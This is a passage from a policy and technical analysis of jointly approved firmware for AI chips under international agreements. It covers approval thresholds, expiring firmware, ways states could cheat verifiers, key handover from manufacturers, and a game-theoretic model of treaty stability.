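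Apple has a related protection in newer devices with a Secure Enclave, the processor that guards a user's keys. This protection ties the keys for the user's data to measurements of the system software, and carrying those keys over to a new version requires the user's passcode. If the San Bernardino phone had kept its passcode limits in firmware with this protection, the FBI would have needed the passcode to install the software meant to help find that passcode.

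An AI chip could require an operator's signature in the same way, but erasing secrets after a forced update would protect an operator less than a phone user. Erasure would protect old data, but the operator would reload its model the next time the chip started, and hostile firmware could then read it. To prevent this, the operator would need to be able to block the update itself.

An operator with that power could refuse a patch to keep a flaw that let it evade a treaty verifier's checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving each operating licence a minimum firmware version. A chip would stop if its firmware was too old or its licence had run out, so an operator with three-month licences could delay a patch by at most three months. Shorter licences would reduce the maximum delay but create more work. For disconnected sites, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, links that carry data in only one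 direction, so that licences could come in without risk of secrets going out.

Under such a rule, the operator could refuse an update only by giving up the use of its chips. Requiring its consent would still prevent secret changes to the firmware, but would no longer protect the operator from updates it knew about and opposed. Giving security fixes and new functions separate version numbers, as with anti-rollback protection, would reduce this problem.

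### Urgent patches, lost keys and blind approval

Joint approval could leave chips vulnerable while approvers deliberate. Suppose five reviews of a patch take 2, 4, 7, 20 and 60 days. Operators would get the patch after 7 days if three approvals were required, and after 60 if all five were. The CoSi paper suggests collecting two signatures from each witness, one confirming that it has seen a statement and one that it has checked it. Chips could accept an urgent patch with only the first kind of signature and require the second within a few weeks. An abusive update labelled as urgent could still do damage in the meantime, so this seems safest for patches that only switch off a faulty feature.

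Lost keys can do more lasting harm. A 3-of-5 group can lose two keys and still approve updates, including one that replaces the missing approvers. If it loses a third, nobody can ever update the chips again. The Open Compute Project, which sets standards for data-centre hardware, requires secure boot designs to allow keys to be revoked or replaced. Approvers would need to do this early and keep backups that a rival could not steal. Designers could also give chips permanent fallback firmware with reduced performance, but Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could patch a flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

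Perhaps the most difficult objection is that approvers may sign code they do not understand. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though several people had to sign each transfer from the wallet. The keys worked as intended, but the thieves had altered the web page the signers relied on, so it showed a routine transfer while they approved a different one. Approvers of AI-chip firmware could make the same mistake if they all relied on the manufacturer's summary of an update.

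Each approver could reduce this risk by using its own tools and stating what it had checked, for example that it had compiled the code itself or tested the chip's network traffic. A state without enough experts could appoint a laboratory to do the checks. An approver that can confirm only that a release is public adds no more than a log witness does, and counting its signature as a judgement about the code would be misleading.

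### Shared equipment for nuclear inspections

Nuclear safeguards are a closer political comparison than phones or software repositories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shares cameras, seals and measuring instruments with regional inspectorates, including Euratom in Europe and ABACC, which Argentina and Brazil founded in 1991 after years of nuclear rivalry. Each inspectorate must reach its own conclusions, so it needs assurance that nobody else has altered the equipment. The partners agree on the equipment and how to use it, but it is unclear whether any of them can formally veto new firmware.

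The United States, Russia and the IAEA faced a harder version of the problem between 1996 and 2002, when they worked on instruments for checking plutonium from nuclear weapons. The state that owned the plutonium had to be sure that an instrument would not reveal weapon secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that it gave genuine results. A later change by either side could have undermined the other's confidence. The three parties never put the instruments into use.

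Inspectors can also examine the instruments in person because there are few of them, which would be much harder with millions of AI chips. Rival states do not seem to have jointly approved firmware for such chips before, so nobody knows how often they would agree on a patch or how long they would take. Laboratories in these states could run a small trial without NVIDIA's cooperation because Caliptra and OpenTitan are open source. They could add a 3-of-5 approval rule to a test device and review a series of real security fixes, with a few backdoors hidden among them to see how many the reviewers catch.

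## Proposals and models for updates approved by several states

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the fullest plan for giving rival states joint control over AI-chip firmware. It accompanies the technical study by the same two researchers (Petrie and Aarne). Their design encloses each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small guarantee processor, which can read the data going in and out and can stop the chip. The processor's firmware contains the rules of use, such as a ban on training very large models unless they pass safety checks, so anyone who can replace the firmware can change the rules.

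Few others seem to have worked on this in detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three of the eight include licensing through firmware and four include kill switches, but the paper has no category for states jointly signing firmware. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, argues that whoever holds the key that signs a chip's licences is the governing authority. It mentions a group of representatives as a possible holder, along with a regulator or an escrow agent.

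### Unanimous approval and expiring firmware

Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme has three rules:

- Every approver must sign each new firmware image. The approvers are major states or blocs, and the manufacturer puts their public keys into the guarantee processor when it assembles the device.
- Each image has an update lifetime, for example three months. If no new image arrives in that time, the device locks.
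- A smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current image.

A chip installs a firmware image only if all *n* approvers have signed it, and runs the image until an expiry date *T*. Any *e* approvers can postpone *T* by signing an extension.

Aarne and Petrie would start with lifetimes of about a month, so that approvers could fix early bugs quickly, and lengthen them as the firmware matured. If AI began to develop so fast that the rules needed frequent revision, approvers could shorten the lifetimes again. A clock in the device would measure the time. They also consider counting the chip's cycles, but an operator could then secretly leave chips idle and save up running time for later. They suggest usage reports as a possible solution.

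Requiring every approver to sign an update protects each of them from rules aimed at it. However, it also lets the approver most willing to take risks block new restrictions for everyone. A larger group gives more protection against abuse, but takes longer to agree and is more likely to include a member who tolerates high risks. Smaller states might see little reason to join a system run by a few powerful ones, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that these smaller states could act together as one approver.

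### How one approver could exploit the scheme

With expiring firmware, an approver who refused to sign an update would stop every chip, whereas without expiry the refusal would only leave the old rules in force. An approver could therefore demand concessions as the expiry date approached. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips would gain the most, because it could refuse to sign, wait for its rivals' chips to lock, and keep using its own.

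Extensions reduce this danger, but only if few signatures are enough. Blocking an extension takes *n* − *e* + 1 refusals, because fewer than *e* approvers are then left to sign. But *e* approvers can also keep old firmware alive against the wishes of the rest. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. With three approvers:

- if *e* = 1, any state can extend old firmware alone, but it takes all three to lock the chips;
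- if *e* = 2, any two can do either;
- if *e* = 3, nobody can extend old firmware without everyone's agreement, but any one state can lock the chips.

Extending old firmware is dangerous because an approver could do it secretly. Suppose new evidence of danger persuades every approver to sign a stricter image. One of them then signs an extension of the previous image and keeps running it in some of its data centres. The chips there receive a valid extension and cannot detect that a newer image exists.

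Remote attestation would help expose this, as long as anti-rollback protection stopped a chip from returning to the old image after an update. But a state could claim that it had lost some chips in transit while it ran them in a hidden data centre. If every chip also needed its own licence, the state could rebuild trust by showing that nobody had issued licences for the missing chips. Petrie and colleagues point out that this is technically harder than showing that someone has issued a licence.

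Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each approving state keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and refuses to sign a conflicting image or extension. They leave the details to further research. The device would have to generate the key itself, because a copy held elsewhere could be used to sign anything. A state without a backup device would lose its vote if its device broke, but a backup would need the same record of past signatures, or the state could sign conflicting versions on the two devices.

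A transparency log might be simpler. If chips accepted an extension only with proof that it was in a public log, the other approvers could find it there. They could not cancel it, but they would know they needed to respond.

Anti-rollback protection gives states another way to cheat. A state could delay installing a stricter firmware image until its rivals had installed theirs and could not go back. For a while, only its chips could do what the new rules forbade. Setting an expiry date for the old image limits this advantage. If the new image came out 20 days before the old one expired, the state would gain at most 20 days.

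The approvers could also write a common start date into the new image. Chips would follow the old rules until then, and states could use attestation beforehand to check that every state was ready. This would require a reliable clock in every chip and a way to call off the start if one state was late. It would also miss any chips that a state had hidden.

Aarne and Petrie consider accepting that any approver can halt the whole industry, on the grounds that AI development may affect everyone and should have every major party's consent. This would be easier to accept if expiry stopped only the chips used for AI research. Chips running finished models, especially in critical systems, could keep operating under more restrictive rules.

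### Votes instead of vetoes

Under k-of-n approval, states could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think that some large companies might also be able to negotiate one. Suppose that there are *n* votes in total, an update needs *k*, and one state has *v*. If that state refuses, the others have *n* − *v* votes left. It can block the update only if

*n* − *v* < *k*, which means *v* ≥ *n* − *k* + 1.

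Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs "at least *n-k* votes" to block new rules, which is one too few. With five votes, for example, the rival powers A and B could have two each, and C, a group of smaller states, could have one.

| Votes needed to approve | Votes needed to block | Who can block alone | Who can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Nobody | Any two of A, B and C |
| 4 | 2 | A or B | A and B together, with or without C |
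| 5 | 1 | A, B or C | Only all three together |

With a threshold of four, A and B can approve an update over C's objection, because together they hold four votes. Aarne and Petrie's wording wrongly implies that C could block it, since *n* − *k* is 1.

The table also shows that a state's number of votes is a poor guide to its influence. With a threshold of three, C has as much influence as A or B despite having half as many votes, because any two of the three can approve an update. Power A would then have to worry about a deal between B and C. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state. The others might want such a rule because of a political dispute, or to force a leading developer to share its technology.

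For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes. One argument for denying them that power is that a large majority could then restrain a state that had become too dominant. States might agree to this if they did not know whether they would later be in the majority or on their own.

### Promises about future updates

States would find it easier to give up a veto if no future rule could restrict certain uses of their chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline ruleset, a fixed set of permitted uses that a chip reverts to when its current firmware expires. They compare it to a bill of rights.

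Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of permitted use. One is any computation on a small cluster of chips with a slow connection to the outside, so that nobody could combine many such clusters into a large one. In a related proposal by Scher and Thiergart, such a cluster has 128 chips, with fast links between them but only enough outside bandwidth for the text that a finished model reads and writes. The other is a specific workload that the authorities have permanently approved, such as running a particular model with its safeguards. Most chips that run finished models might then need no licence.

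A baseline generous enough to protect operators would leave the approvers little to control. Permanent approval is also risky because people may not discover what a model can do until long after its release. States that could each approve workloads for themselves could use this power to escape the joint rules. Even a good baseline would probably not satisfy a major state that feared losing the ability to do advanced AI research. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be too difficult for early versions of their design.

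Another possibility is to limit what future rules may contain. Some limits are easy to build into hardware. *Resourced Authority*, for example, describes a chip that enforces a computing budget no licence can exceed. But states would most want a promise that future rules will not favour or harm particular states, and that is very hard to turn into a test a chip can carry out.

A rule that restrictions can only loosen is more practical. Aarne and Petrie note that it needs hardly any new technology, because operators who are free to refuse updates will install only those that benefit them. They imagine a serious AI incident after which states ban all computations above a moderate size on new chips, and later add exceptions for those they judge safe. The new chips would first go to data centres that only run approved models. However, better algorithms could make computations below the limit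 dangerous, and the approving states could not lower the limit.

The same freedom to refuse updates would let operators leave security flaws unpatched. More generally, a chip cannot determine the purpose of a new function, so a firm guarantee against abuse requires a physical limit on what any firmware can do, and that limit also constrains welcome updates.

| Permanent promise | Abuse it prevents | What else it rules out |
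|---|---|---|
| No firmware can send out information about workloads | Covert surveillance through the firmware | Usage logs and compute counts for a later treaty |
| No firmware can stop or slow the chip | Shutdown from abroad | Operating licences, and expiry dates that force operators to replace flawed firmware |
| Nobody can change the list of approvers | A takeover of the approval process | Admitting a new state or replacing a stolen key |
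| Nobody can change the baseline ruleset | Gradual loss of the permitted uses | Closing a loophole in it |

States could avoid some of this conflict by making commitments that expire. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner subjects its chips to a ruleset for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early. Rival states could take turns committing a few more chips at a time. If each renewed its commitment well before the old one ended, a failure to renew would give the other side some warning. A buyer who fears what a future government might do would benefit less, because the protection ends when the commitment expires.

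### A model of when states would keep to an agreement

Aarne and Petrie also use a simple game to ask whether states would keep to an agreement that restricted AI development. Two equal powers each choose between cooperating and secretly breaking the rules to get ahead. Once one is caught, both race without limits. The model has four values:

- cooperation is worth 1 to each side;
- winning the race is worth *w*;
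- losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides, which happens with probability *p*;
- if there is no catastrophe, the side that broke the rules first wins with probability *q*.

Breaking the rules is then worth *w*(1 − *p*)*q* on average, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie assume that *w* is at most 1.5 and *p* is at least 10%. They base *p* partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and they argue that the danger would be higher without cooperation. With their values, the agreement is stable as long as *q* is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%.

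The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. This table gives the highest *q* at which the agreement is still stable.

| Value of winning (*w*) | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

Every figure in the bottom row is below 50%, so in those cases a state would break the agreement even if moving first gave it no advantage in the race.

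Aarne and Petrie's appendix gives the wrong threshold for very high risks. It states that the agreement is stable for any *q* if the risk *p* is above 1/*w*, but setting *q* = 1 in their own formula gives 1 − 1/*w*. The correct threshold is therefore 33% rather than 67% if *w* is 1.5, and 67% rather than 33% if *w* is 3. The main text also prints the assumption about *w* as "≥1.5", although the argument only works if *w* is at most 1.5.

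The most doubtful assumption, as Aarne and Petrie recognise, is that defeat is no better than a catastrophe, since most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on *q* would fall from 74% to about 68%. The two sides may also start from unequal positions. With *w* again at 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17% or if its rival offered concessions.

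The model does not include votes or signatures, but it is relevant to firmware. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements in which chips only report what they are doing with agreements in which chips enforce the rules. If a state breaks a reporting agreement, its rival can respond at once, which keeps *q* close to 50%. Under an enforced agreement, if a state breaks the controls on its own chips, its rival's chips are still restricted, and the cheater can withhold the signature needed to release them. They therefore think reporting agreements would probably be more stable, although both sides would keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power that they could use in a sudden race.

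Reporting also puts less pressure on operators. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient if chips only need to attest how operators use them, because the attestation shows which version each chip is running. An operator who distrusts an update could decline it and keep using the chips, though others would be suspicious.

### Handing over from a national key

If rival states reach an agreement, many of their chips will probably already accept firmware from a single manufacturer. Petrie and colleagues sketch a scenario in which companies first add attestation to protect their models and comply with export controls. A serious incident then leads governments to use the same features for an international agreement, even though no international body supervised the chips' production. Experts from the other side would review the design documents and source code, and take sample chips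 apart.

In principle, transferring control would take one update. The manufacturer would sign a last image containing the approvers' public keys and the joint rule. The chip would accept it under the old rule and apply the new one from then on. But a rival would have several reasons to doubt that the manufacturer's key was now useless:

- The permanent boot code may still trust the key. If only a later program counts the approvers' signatures, the manufacturer can replace the program before it and skip the joint rule.
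- The manufacturer may have signed a secret image before the handover, with a very high security version number. Destroying the key would not cancel that signature, and nobody could prove that no copy of the key remained.
- The chip may have other ways in, such as a debugging connection, a factory test mode or another control processor with its own firmware.
- The manufacturer may also have certified the chip's attestation key, in which case a dishonest manufacturer could have built a chip that reports a handover without carrying it out.

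Permanently revoking the old key in hardware would deal with the first two problems. The boot code would check a fuse and reject every image that relied on the old key, no matter when the manufacturer had signed it. But the boot code would then need another key to trust, and fuses like Caliptra's cannot add one.

| What a handover needs | Whether an update can add it after sale |
|---|---|
| Replaceable key slots that the boot code checks | No. Designers must provide for new keys before sale |
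| Permanent revocation of the old key | No. It needs fuses and boot code that reads them |
| Boot code that outsiders can audit | The manufacturer can publish the code later, but cannot correct it |
| Counting signatures and checking expiry dates | Yes, but whoever controls an earlier program can bypass the checks |
| A trustworthy clock | No. Firmware can count cycles instead, which is weaker |

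The approvers should confirm that the chip starts with a jointly signed image before they blow the fuse. Otherwise, a mistake could leave the chip with no usable key.

Even a chip with all these features would have to match its published design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. They would then have to recognise the alteration. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) list checking a scanned chip against its design files as an open research problem, and warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey that found no single method gives enough assurance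 against a highly capable attacker. The attacks it covers include swapping the silicon inside a chip's package, which no firmware update can repair.

Another of Aarne and Petrie's designs could let two blocs avoid trusting the same processor. Each bloc makes its own guarantee processor to a common specification, and the device locks if the two processors' outputs differ. A bloc that secretly changed its processor's firmware would cause a mismatch instead of gaining control. Both sides would still have to trust the case and the part that compares the outputs, and they would need to install legitimate updates at the same time. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the extra processor might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5% to 10%.

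*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists these guarantee processors among the mechanisms that still need research, along with remote attestation strong enough for governance. Any handover would depend on such attestation.

### States that want no foreign update path

A state that can make its own AI chips may see no reason to give foreigners any say over the chips' firmware. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes an emerging licensing system in which a country's ability to train its own leading models may depend on White House approval. The commentary is about access to chips, but a foreign signing key would extend the same dependence to chips that a country already has.

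*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that chip manufacturers would rather meet one multilateral standard than separate requirements for each country. It suggests starting with subsidised pilots in hospitals, farming services and schools. These incentives might persuade governments with no chip industry and manufacturers, but a state worried about its military would want better reasons to agree.

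Aarne and Petrie accept that states with their own chip industry could gradually leave an agreement by making chips without guarantee processors. They think this would happen slowly enough for others to react, and note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. States could deliberately spread production across countries so that none could leave on its own, but a state trying to escape dependence on foreign suppliers is unlikely to agree to that.

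Two reports on verification suggest avoiding the problem by monitoring chips from outside. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing simple verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where both could analyse the evidence without revealing secrets. They think a few years of serious effort could make this possible. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace advanced technology, for example by letting inspectors count chips and install cameras. They also think engineers could design and test one kind of separate guarantee processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

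Harack and colleagues expect that inspectors walking through a data centre would learn few secrets, but they consider frequent, detailed inspection of millions of chips infeasible. They would have inspectors check a site at the start, after repairs, and when the other side requests it. If some checks are only possible on site, inspectors would also visit at random.

Monitoring from outside leaves each state in control of its own accelerators' firmware, but the monitoring devices will need updates too. If a device can only observe, a hostile update is less dangerous, because the update might leak information but could not stop the chips. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also limits leaks, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. It uses passive optical splitters so people can observe the components they distrust, and it changes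 the timing of outgoing data so that nobody can hide a message in the timing.

An agreement might not need a shutdown function in firmware either. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that states would gather their AI chips in monitored facilities, where the operator could cut the power to all of them from a single point. They consider only whether this is technically possible, not objections about sovereignty. Still, a government might more readily accept inspectors who can see that a building has no power than a foreign-held key that can lock its computers.

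### If the approvers collude

Joint approval protects other countries only while the approving states disagree. Two rival powers might both want to prevent other countries from training advanced models, and their vetoes would not protect a third country with no vote. Even with three approvers, two could threaten to withhold extensions until the third gave in. The methods in the two verification reports would reduce what colluding states could do, because inspectors and devices that only observe cannot change a chip's rules.

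Where chips do enforce rules, Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Aarne and Petrie show how a licence could achieve this. If a chip accepts a licence from any one of several major states, it stops only when all of them refuse to issue one. An operator abroad would therefore be safe from a shutdown as long as one licensor supported it. But any licensor could also protect an ally that had broken the agreement, so the arrangement suits buyers who fear abuse better than verifiers who fear cheating.
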